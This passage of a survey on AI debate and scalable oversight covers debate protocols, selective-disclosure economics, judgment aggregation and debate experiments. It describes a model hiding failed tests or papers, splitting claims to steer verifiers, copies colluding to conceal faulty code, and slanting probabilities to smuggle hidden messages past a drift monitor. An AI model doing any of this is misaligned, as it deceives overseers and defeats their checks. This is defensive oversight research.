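The guarantee covers average performance over a range of questions and may fail on any particular one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof builds it with a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained, so that his strategy keeps up with changes in hers.

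### Barnes's objection

In an online discussion of the 2025 version, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the title, "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the title in the revised version, although their abstract says only that the protocol "mitigates" the problem under certain assumptions.

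A commenter asked Barnes whether she had always thought that obfuscation threatened only the acceptance of true arguments, or whether she thought that proving a suitable Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. In the first case, the commenter suggested, the result should still be significant news to most people who worried about the problem. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a problem of accepting true arguments, since people could already reject everything that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

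Barnes seems right about the arguments that worried her most, long ones that fail if a single step is wrong. The protocol rejects those whether they are true or false. But it is a real improvement for arguments with more evidence than they need, which a dishonest debater could also obfuscate in ordinary recursive debate.

How much this matters depends on how many real questions have such evidence. Another participant pointed out that stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The reply was that stability can be traded against the size of the argument, and that the important factor is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying. Stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but somebody has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

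One participant suggested testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook. The participant was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

Another objection in the discussion concerns how a model frames questions. Suppose people tend to rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Alice can exploit this because she writes and picks the sub-claims, and Bob then has to contradict either the people or himself. The reply agreed that this was a big issue. Debate is a quicker way to get the verdict that people would reach by checking the whole tree, so if their bias would make that verdict wrong, debate may well reproduce the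 mistake.

The second concerns what Bob knows. When a participant asked why Alice couldn't hide a flaw from him, the answer was that the theorem gives both debaters the same learnt shortcuts, as if they were copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Counting the lies that a false claim needs

In a later protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims. He doesn't have to give probabilities.

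They give the example of a model that has carried out a social-science project and defends one of its statistical assumptions. People have agreed to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice lists 99 papers and says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are lies. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a 26% chance of hitting a lie. However long the list is, if Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption and her conclusion is false, she must be lying about at least a sixth of the list, so Bob's chance is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

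Now suppose she says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single lie is enough to create that majority, so Bob may have to check all 50 papers to find it.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any aggregation rule. Take the answers that Alice has given for her sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of those answers that would reverse her conclusion if all of them were wrong. In the case of the 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. To get the sensitivity, give every sensitive block a weight w of zero or more and make the total as large as possible:

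maximise Σ w(block), such that for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the limits are sums of weighted quantities. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the two have the same optimal value. The dual puts weights t of zero or more on the sub-claims instead:

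minimise Σ t(sub-claim), such that for each sensitive block, the weights of the sub-claims in it add up to at least 1.

The first program describes how well a liar can hide by spreading suspicion over many different blocks. Bob uses the dual to choose which sub-claim to check, picking each with probability proportional to its weight t. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. One check then catches a lie with probability at least 1/sensitivity.

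| Aggregation rule | Alice's answers | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance that one check catches a false conclusion (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 must be true | all 20 true | 20 | 5% |
| Most of 99 must be true | 50 true | 50 | 2% |
| Most of 99 must be true | 66 true | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most of 99 must be true | all 99 true | 2.0 | 51% |
| At least one of 3 must be true | all 3 true | 1 | 100% |

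When every sub-claim must be true, the sensitivity equals the number of sub-claims. At the other extreme, if any one of three successful trials would be enough to support the conclusion and Alice says all three worked, she can be wrong about the conclusion only if she is wrong about all three, so Bob can check any one of them.

The weights needn't be equal. Suppose an update is safe if the installer is genuine and at least one of two backup trials worked, and Alice says that the installer is genuine and both trials worked. Her conclusion that the update is safe is false if the installer is fake or both trials failed. In the dual, the installer can have a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of 1/2, for a sensitivity of 2. Bob therefore checks the installer half the time and each trial a quarter of the time, and he catches a false conclusion at least half the time. If he checked each of the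 three with equal probability, he would catch a fake installer only a third of the time.

A split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. Chen and colleagues require a related but more restrictive form of robustness, in which every answer counts equally. They also need the whole computation to be fixed at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice split her claims as the debate goes on.

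### The protocol and why it works

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, a depth d and a limit ρ on the sensitivity. The debate then runs like this:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the aggregation rule doesn't lead from these answers to the one she has to defend, she loses.
3. Bob works out the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
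4. Otherwise, Bob uses the weights to draw one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After d levels, a person answers the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice's first answer is wrong. At least one of her answers to the sub-claims must also be wrong, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse her conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at every level, so after d levels the probability that the person receives a sub-claim Alice answered wrongly is at least ρ^(−d), unless she has already lost.

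With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. If each split has 99 parts, the full tree has 970,299 leaves, but 191 runs with one human answer each are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer her own sub-claims and keep the sensitivity within the limit.

This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for each individual question and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. A trained Bob would not need a new strategy each time Alice changed hers, and he doesn't have to know which of her answers are wrong.

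However, the proof assumes that people never make mistakes, which is a demanding condition because each run has only a low chance of catching a false claim. If people wrongly reject 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. If they also wrongly accept 1% of false sub-claims, a false claim might fail about 2.5% of runs and a true one 1%. Telling those rates apart would take many more runs.

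### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human answers needed can't fall much below ρ^d, even if Bob and the judge work together, see the full tree from the start, and can ask people any questions in any order.

The proof compares a world where all of Alice's answers are correct with one where a sensitive block of leaves is false, which makes her conclusion false too. The weights w from the first linear program let us choose that block at random so that each leaf is in it with probability at most 1/R, where R is the sensitivity of the whole tree. A checker who asks m questions therefore checks a leaf in the block with probability at most m/R. If the checker misses the block, she sees the same answers in both worlds and can't tell them apart.

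Sensitivity multiplies from level to level, so if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, R is at least ρ^d for d levels. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker needs at least 58 human answers to be right 95% of the time in either world. This holds for any debate protocol, as long as the leaves are all different questions and the only way to learn what people think is to ask them.

A better protocol might be possible if the second condition does not hold. For a database, Chen and colleagues need only a single look-up. They encode the database as a low-degree polynomial, and since two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, one comparison at a random point will probably expose a false list of entries. Nobody knows how to encode human judgement this way. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could, because it would be like reading the program that produces a person's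 judgements, but they do not rule out another way around the limit.

### What is left of the model's choices

These rules remove much of the advantage a model gets from spreading an argument over many steps. If the system administrator's update depends on twenty steps that must all work, the split has a sensitivity of 20, so a limit of 4 rules it out. The model then has to find a better-supported argument or give up the claim.

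The model could try to get under the sensitivity limit by splitting more gradually. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,024 steps to hold. Splitting it into 1,024 parts at once has a sensitivity of 1,024. If the model instead splits the claim in two, then each half in two, and so on for ten levels, every split has a sensitivity of only 2 and passes. But the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run is still only 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. Splitting gradually makes each split look safer without reducing the number of human answers, so the organisers have to limit the depth as well as the sensitivity.

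The same arithmetic applies to honest arguments. A correct mathematical proof depends on every step, and so does a sound argument that a program is secure. Organisers can raise the limit to allow such arguments, but then they need about as many human answers as there are steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions fall into two groups. Debaters would write the precise ones as proofs for a program such as Lean to check, and people would judge the rest, where evidence is noisy but plentiful. It is unknown whether important questions divide so neatly. The question "Is this update safe?" seems to belong to both groups, since it depends on exact facts about code and on loose judgements about how people will use it.

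All the proofs also assume that the listed sub-claims settle the question. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the aggregation rule must turn correct answers about the sub-claims into the correct answer about the claim, and reject any list for which this fails. They require that people can easily verify this property. But Ought's participants often got this judgement wrong when they overlooked missing evidence, and a sensitivity check doesn't help with it.

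Suppose 120 papers deal with the model's statistical assumption, and only 45 support it. Alice lists those 45 and 15 of the others. On her list, 45 of 60 papers support the assumption, a comfortable majority with a sensitivity of 3. Every answer she gives is true, so Bob can't catch her in a lie however many papers he draws from her list. She wins every run unless somebody notices that 60 papers are missing.

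## Theory of selective disclosure: steering with true claims

In the example of the 120 papers, Alice wins with true answers because nobody notices the 60 papers she left out. But a judge who knows that 120 papers exist can reject the claim without finding the missing ones, by assuming that none of them supports Alice and counting 45 out of 120. Economists have studied this kind of scepticism since the early 1980s, in models where a seller or an expert can hide facts but can't forge them. They use the term selective disclosure for showing only some of the relevant true facts to influence a decision, and they have worked out when a sceptical audience can defeat it.

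### Why silence can give a bad result away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that a seller who faces sceptical buyers ends up disclosing everything. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Suppose an update went through four security tests, and the model knows how many it passed. The system administrator thinks that all five results, from zero to four, are equally likely. The more tests she believes the update passed, the more machines she will install it on, and the model wants as many machines as possible. It can show her the true result or show nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

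1. If silence meant nothing, she would expect the average result, which is two passes. A model with three or four passes does better by showing them.
2. Silence therefore points to zero, one or two passes, with an average of one. A model with two passes now does better by showing them.
3. That leaves zero or one, with an average of a half, so a model with one pass shows it too.
4. Only a model with zero passes has nothing to gain by showing its result, so silence means zero.

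Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen without an opponent or a rule that forces disclosure, but only under certain conditions. The model must be able to prove its result without giving anything up, and must be unable to fake one. The administrator must know that the model has the result and which way it is trying to steer her. She must also follow the reasoning to the end, and the model must predict that she will. If she stops after the first step and takes silence to mean one pass, a model with zero passes can stay silent and be treated as if it had one.

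The administrator may not know whether the model has the result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that complete truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when the audience is unsure how much the sender knows. In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody ran the tests, and the model can't prove that nobody did. An untested update would pass two tests on average, so silence is now weaker evidence of a poor result. A model with two or more passes still shows them, but a model with zero or one stays silent, and the administrator expects about 1.6 passes when she hears nothing.

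The same problem arises when the model shows thirty-nine passed tests and leaves out the failed one. If the administrator knows there were forty tests, she can count the missing one as a failure, but if she doesn't, thirty-nine passes look like a perfect record. A register of every test, written before the model presents its evidence, would let her notice that one is missing without knowing its result.

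### An opponent with the missing evidence

A less sceptical judge might get the same information by listening to two sides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that a judge may not need competition if they reason well and know what the parties could show and what they want. For a judge who lacks that knowledge or takes evidence at face value, competition isn't always enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

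In the example with 120 papers, Bob wants the judge to reject the claim, so he gains by producing the 60 papers that Alice left out. The judge only has to count the papers that Alice and Bob present, and she can do this without suspecting anything or knowing how many papers there are.

This works because Bob has the papers and wants her to see them. Two copies of one model might argue for opposite answers but both prefer that the judge never learns a certain fact, such as which model wrote the faulty code in the update, if it was theirs. Neither would mention it, and a judge who relied on their rivalry would miss it.

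### Are people sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not unravel completely.

The experimenters also asked the players what they believed. The amount senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they had repeated feedback, so the senders who kept quiet had correctly judged that silence would benefit them.

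This is direct evidence against one of the assumptions behind unravelling, and the role of feedback makes it more worrying for people who check a model's sub-claims. An administrator may never find out which facts a model withheld about an update that happened to work, so she has few chances to learn how much to infer from an omission, while a model in training gets a reward after every attempt and can learn how people react to omissions. Her task is also harder because a list of thirty-nine sub-claims looks complete, whereas a receiver in a disclosure game can see that the sender has shown nothing.

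The game was far simpler than a technical argument, though, and the results don't show how sceptical an expert reviewer would be. A fixed rule such as "treat every unlisted test as failed" might also help people who wouldn't draw that conclusion themselves.

### When there is time for only two arguments

Such a rule doesn't help if nobody has time to go through a complete list. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Five independent aspects each favour one outcome, and the correct outcome is the one that at least three favour. The debaters know all five aspects, but the listener knows none and can hear only two arguments. A debater can't lie, and can only point to aspects that favour his own side.

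The five aspects can combine in 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein compared decision rules by counting how many of the 32 each rule gets wrong. Suppose the aspects are five audits of the update, and a model trying to get it installed is allowed to show the administrator two favourable ones. If she installs the update whenever she sees any two favourable audits, she is wrong in the ten combinations where exactly two are favourable.

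She can do better by dividing the audits into two groups, audits 1–3 and audits 4–5, and installing the update only if the model shows two favourable audits from the same group. An update with at least three favourable audits always has two in the same group, so she never rejects a good one. She accepts a bad update only if its two favourable audits are in the same group, which happens in four combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a single speaker does better.

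Under this rule, audits 1 and 2 persuade her but audits 1 and 4 don't, although all the audits are equally informative. If the model had three favourable audits, it could have shown two from one group. Showing audits 1 and 4 reveals that it couldn't, so she learns something about the audits she hasn't seen.

Adding an opponent reduces the number of wrong combinations to three if the debaters speak in turn. In the best rule Glazer and Rubinstein found, Alice points to one aspect that favours her, and Bob wins only if he can answer with one of the aspects listed beside it.

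| Alice points to aspect | Bob must answer with aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The rule wrongly lets Alice win if only aspects 1 and 2 favour her, or only 3 and 4, and wrongly makes her lose if only 1, 3 and 5 do. Strangely, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 counts as an answer to the other. Every optimal rule has some such pair. If both debaters must speak at the same time, the best rule gets five combinations wrong, which is worse than hearing only one side.

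People seem to have an intuition for rules of this kind. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the students have time to reply with only one city where it improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group of 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that answering "Bangkok" with a city other than Manila sounds like admitting that education got worse in Manila too. But the students were choosing the reply they thought strongest, so the survey doesn't show that this reply would persuade anyone.

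The optimal rule is also hard to use, because it depends on an arbitrary numbering that nobody would think of in conversation. With the five cities, a natural rule is to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. That rule leads to wrong decisions for seven combinations. Requiring a single speaker to name two cities from the same group leads to only four, so adding an opponent under a natural rule can make the listener's decisions worse.

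Fixing the order in advance is a simpler way to limit selection. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a setting from Fishman and Hagerty (1990) in which a speaker may show only one of several equally informative signals. The best rule puts the signals in order and treats the one he shows as an admission that all the earlier ones were unfavourable. The administrator could number the forty tests before the model sees any results and ask for the first one that the update passed. If the model showed her test 7, she would conclude that the update had failed the first six.

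All these rules assume that debaters can't lie. If Alice is allowed to lie, the listener can avoid errors altogether with a different rule. Alice names three aspects that she claims favour her, and Bob wins if and only if he shows that one of them favours him. Bob has to prove only one thing, which saves work in much the way recursive debate does. Both methods fail when an argument is obfuscated, because Bob has to know which of Alice's claims is false.

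### Letting the speaker choose what to check

A listener who can check something herself might not need an opponent. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) considered a speaker whose request is justified or unjustified depending on two aspects that only he knows. The listener can check at most one of them. A mechanism fixes what the speaker may say, which aspect the listener then checks and whether she accepts the request. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the mechanism that makes her decision correct as often as possible.

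It matters who picks the aspect to verify. Suppose an update has independent security and reliability scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The update is worth installing if the scores add up to at least 100, and the administrator has time to verify only one.

If she picks a score at random and accepts anything from 50 upwards, she is wrong 25% of the time, and half of her errors are good updates that she rejects. If the model picks the score and she keeps her threshold at 50, she is still wrong 25% of the time, but now every error is a bad update that she installs. If the model picks and she raises the threshold to about 67, she is wrong about 17% of the time. The model will pick the higher score, so its choice carries information, but she benefits only if she raises her threshold when the model picks.

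*Selected Facts* analyses a related game in which the sender always wants a proposal accepted, and the receiver wants to accept it only if its aspects are good enough on average. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, she doesn't always reveal the strongest fact in her favour, so the receiver has to allow for the possibility that she is understating her case.

### Asking a panel

The discussion so far has assumed that one person weighs the evidence. When several verifiers vote, the choice of questions can determine the outcome even if the model hides nothing and every verifier reasons consistently.

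Suppose three verifiers consider two sub-claims about the update. P is "the update contains no malicious code", and Q is "the update can restore a backup". The update is safe only if both are true. The table shows what each verifier believes about P and Q, and how they would have to answer three other questions to be consistent.

| | P | Q | P and Q | At least one of P and Q | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
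| First verifier | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second verifier | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Third verifier | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". A model can therefore get the update installed by asking about P and Q separately and requiring that both be accepted, or get it blocked by putting "P and Q" to a vote as a single claim.

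The model can also get the update blocked without asking about the whole claim. "P and Q" is true exactly when at least one of the two is true and they are either both true or both false, so the model can split the claim into those two parts instead. The majority accepts the first part but rejects the second. The same panel, with the same beliefs and aggregation rule, now rejects the claim, even though the two splits are logically equivalent.

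Longer arguments widen the gap between the votes on individual steps and the verifiers' judgments of the whole argument. If five verifiers judge twenty steps, and each rejects four steps that nobody else rejects, every step passes by four votes to one even though all five verifiers think the argument fails.

Majority voting is not the only method with this problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that, for questions like these, no method can satisfy all of the following conditions:

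- It works for every combination of consistent individual answers.
- It gives every voter the same influence.
- It decides each proposition by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that proposition.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group answers.

A group must therefore give up at least one of these conditions. For example, it can vote only on the sub-claims and deduce the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion. In *Judgment Aggregation and Agenda Manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) studied how a group's answer to one question can depend on which other questions are on the agenda, and how this gives power to whoever chooses the questions.

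Voting on sub-claims separately can be more accurate than voting on the whole claim. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each of the three verifiers is right about each of them 90% of the time, independently. Separate majority votes then accept both sub-claims about 94% of the time, while a single majority vote accepts "P and Q" about 91% of the time. The danger comes from letting a model that can predict the verifiers' votes choose between the two methods, or among equivalent splits.

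The organisers could choose the method before they know the question, and they could also ask every verifier about the conclusion to reveal any conflict. But people split long arguments because nobody can judge the whole. If each verifier sees only one step, as Ought's participants did, nobody can tell when the steps together fail to support the conclusion.

### Winning for a second purpose

In the cases so far, the speaker wants a particular verdict, so the listener can interpret every choice as a sign of what the speaker is hiding. That becomes harder if the speaker also has a goal the listener isn't thinking about. Holland and colleagues study this situation in a framework they call strategic interactive oversight, which treats a debate both as a way to check a claim and as a channel for passing on information.

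In their bridge example, proving that the bridge is unsafe is the task, and hinting at neglected maintenance is the second purpose. Holland and colleagues write the debater's overall goal as

U = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ is the score on the task, Ψ is the score on the second purpose, and λ measures how much the second purpose matters to the debater. The debater considers only strategies that do well enough on the task and chooses the one with the highest U. If only one strategy did well enough, the second purpose would make no difference. In practice a true claim usually has many good arguments, which leaves the debater free to choose among them.

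A search problem shows how a correct answer can carry extra information. A program must find one marked entry in a long list, and any marked entry counts as correct. One half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other. If the program checks random positions until it finds a mark, its answer comes from the half with more marked entries 75% of the time, so the answer gives a clue about which half has more. The program can also send a deliberate message while still returning only correct answers, by looking slightly more often in the second half to signal "yes" and in the first half to signal "no".

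### How much a debater can reveal

Holland and colleagues measure this effect using the 2023 debate protocol in which Alice states a probability for each step and Bob may object. An honest Alice estimates each probability from random samples. A slanted Alice knows the answer to some side question, and adds a small Δ to every probability if that answer is "yes" or subtracts Δ if it is "no". Bob estimates each probability himself and objects if Alice's differs from his by at least 1/(2d).

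Here d measures precision, not the depth of the debate. It equals 150K rounded up, where K describes how much small errors in the probabilities can affect the final result. A larger d means that Bob tolerates smaller differences.

If Δ is below 1/(16d), the slant has almost no effect on the verdict. Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself ends in "yes". A larger slant risks exceeding Bob's tolerance, so Alice's chance of winning is at most the chance that the slant and the random sampling errors together stay within that tolerance, plus one percentage point.

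Meanwhile the information builds up. If h is the verifier's initial uncertainty about the side question, measured in bits, and T is the number of steps, the debate reveals at least some constant times

h × min(1, Δ²T).

This bound doubles when the debate is twice as long and quadruples when the slant is twice as large, until it levels off. The proof assumes that the side question is uncertain at the start and that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%, because a nearly certain step leaves little room for a slant.

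With K = 1, d is 150, and the theorem requires the slant to be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. A coin with about this much slant lands heads 50.04% of the time. It looks fair after a hundred tosses, but millions of tosses can distinguish it from one that lands heads 49.96% of the time. The result might matter for long computations by machines, but it guarantees almost no disclosure in a debate of a few dozen steps.

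Bob's objection can also reveal the secret, because the verifier then sees Alice's exact figure for the disputed step. An honest estimate from R samples is a whole number of "yes" answers divided by R, so the verifier can tell from the exact figure whether Alice added or subtracted Δ, except in special cases where both would lead to the same set of possible figures.

The theorems cover a debater who nudges the probabilities for a fixed series of steps, whereas the debater in the bridge example chooses which evidence to present. Choosing evidence could have a much stronger influence than a nudge of 0.04 percentage points, but the theorems don't measure it.

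Their measure also counts information revealed rather than false beliefs. A slanted Alice gives away the true answer. Suppose instead that a debater always hints at neglected maintenance, whether or not there was any. The hints would contain no information about the real cause, so the measure would be zero even if every judge blamed the maintenance crew. Holland and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could define the second purpose by how close the verifier's beliefs come to a chosen target, which would cover this case, but they prove nothing about that version. They cite work in which language models manipulated beliefs without direct falsehoods, but they ran no tests of their own on people or models.

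### Looking for drift

Rewarding Alice for staying close to human judgements would not necessarily stop her, because she might gain more from the second purpose than she loses in reward. Holland and colleagues propose giving Bob another kind of objection. In ordinary cross-examination he can challenge a single statement. In the extended version he can also claim that Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over the last W rounds. The verifier then does the following:

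1. She puts each of the W steps to people many times to estimate the correct probability.
2. She subtracts Alice's figure from her own estimate at each step and averages the differences, keeping their signs.
3. If the average is at least 1/(4d√W) in either direction, Alice loses. Otherwise she wins.

Honest errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so their average shrinks as the window gets longer, while a steady slant remains. A window of 100 rounds can therefore reveal a slant ten times smaller than a single round can.

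Holland and colleagues prove that an Alice who defends a correct claim without slanting it wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If she slants every figure by at least 1/(d√W), she wins against an honest Bob with probability at most 1/150. The original protocol leaves only slants smaller than 1/(16d) unpunished, so the guarantee covers any of these only if the window W is longer than 256 rounds. Halving the smallest slant it covers requires a window four times as long.

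If the steps needed human judgement, each such objection would require more than 50 billion answers under the protocol's constants, with K = 1 and a window of 1,024 rounds. The proof shows that such a check can work in principle, but a practical version would need far fewer samples or an automatic source of answers. Holland and colleagues also suggest limiting who can read the transcript, shortening debates or making debaters round their figures, but note that each change could affect how often the verdict is correct.

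The guarantee covers only a slant that always points the same way, so Alice could avoid the drift check by alternating. If the answer to the side question is "yes", she adds Δ at odd-numbered steps and subtracts it at even-numbered ones. If it is "no", she does the reverse. Over any even number of rounds her slants cancel, so the average looks unslanted, but each step reveals as much as before to anyone who knows the pattern. Bob could check for this pattern, but Alice and the intended reader could then agree on another.

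## Debate experiments with human and model judges

The economic models predict that a judge will see evidence one speaker leaves out if an opponent has it and gains by showing it. Experiments on debate test something close to this prediction. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, called the consultant. In both set-ups the advisers choose what to tell the judge, but only a debater has a reason to reveal what another adviser left out.

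### Questions about a hidden text

Michael and others (2023) asked people to judge questions about a text that only the advisers could read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single consultant, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, when both consultant and judge were people, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The thirty-nine passed tests in the earlier example mislead the system administrator in the same way. In a debate, an opponent who has read the text can point the judge to a passage she wouldn't have known to ask about.

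Khan and others (2024) replaced the people with language models and found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the experimenters optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* takes this as a sign that some of the gain comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than checking better. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. On these tasks, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy, and when nothing was hidden from the judges, it didn't consistently beat letting them answer alone.

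The experiments on hidden texts are therefore fairly good evidence that an opponent can correct a selective account, but they make this easy because both debaters have the whole text, so the opponent can always find what the other side left out. A second model arguing against the software update, however, might not have the log of the failed test.

### A critic on problems the judge can see

In May 2026, "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models" reported a test in which the judge saw the whole problem. A proposer model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic model read the solution and either agreed or disagreed. A judge model weaker than both then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argued alone. The models were not assigned answers to defend, which makes this baseline fairer than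 one where the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time.

The test used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages their scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

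Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points on three pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two. On the three where it helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before. The critic helped by pointing out things the proposer's explanation had left out, such as an input on which the program failed. A second adviser who argued for an answer independently, instead of criticising the first adviser's answer, did not close the gap on the programming problems.

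The critics that helped were better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and those judges checked the critics' claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. One of these judges had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when only the proposer spoke, but in only 16–31% when a critic was also present. A critic who names the missing fact therefore doesn't help a judge who treats the objection as just another opinion.

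Longer exchanges added almost nothing. In the three pairings with a gain, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. One independent objection to the model's list might help the system administrator nearly as much as a full debate, if she can check it.

Five pairings are too few to show why debate works in some cases and fails in others. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain on one programming pairing from 14 points to 7. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewritten in June 2026, adds mathematics problems. Its explanation, which differs from their paper's, is that the judge must be above some threshold of capability for debate to help.

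### Advisers who may change their minds

Debate did worse than two separate reports in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Two strong models answered expert-level multiple-choice questions, and the experimenters kept 620 on which exactly one of them was right. A small model then judged, with help from the two advisers in one of three forms:

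- In debate, each adviser defended its original answer for five turns and could not concede.
- In double consultancy, each adviser wrote its case without seeing the other's.
- In disagreement resolution, the advisers looked for the premise or step on which they disagreed, called the crux, and either could adopt the other's answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

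| Advisers | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better adviser's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Both pairs | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Debate did no better on average, although its results ranged from 33% to 69% depending on the questions and the judge.

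Disagreement resolution looks much better, but the judge contributed little to its 62.1% score. The two adviser models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The score therefore mostly measures how often the advisers reach the right answer through discussion. Always trusting the better adviser's first answer would have scored slightly higher.

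Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest adviser could defeat either method. This is a serious gap if a model chooses sub-claims to mislead, because the advisers pick the crux themselves, and once they agree about it, almost nothing they say gets rejected.

It is still unclear why debate helped on three pairings in one study and did so badly in the other. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap. A judge can try out an input that is supposed to break a program, but a small model that answers only a fifth of expert questions correctly may have no way to test either side's claims. The rules also differed, because the critic in "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models" could agree with a correct solution, while in Jiang and colleagues' study, one debater in every dispute had to keep defending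 a wrong answer.

The judge's strength also seems to matter. Jiang and colleagues tried different judges with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points with the stronger ones. That would fit the idea that debate needs a judge above some threshold of strength.

### People as judges

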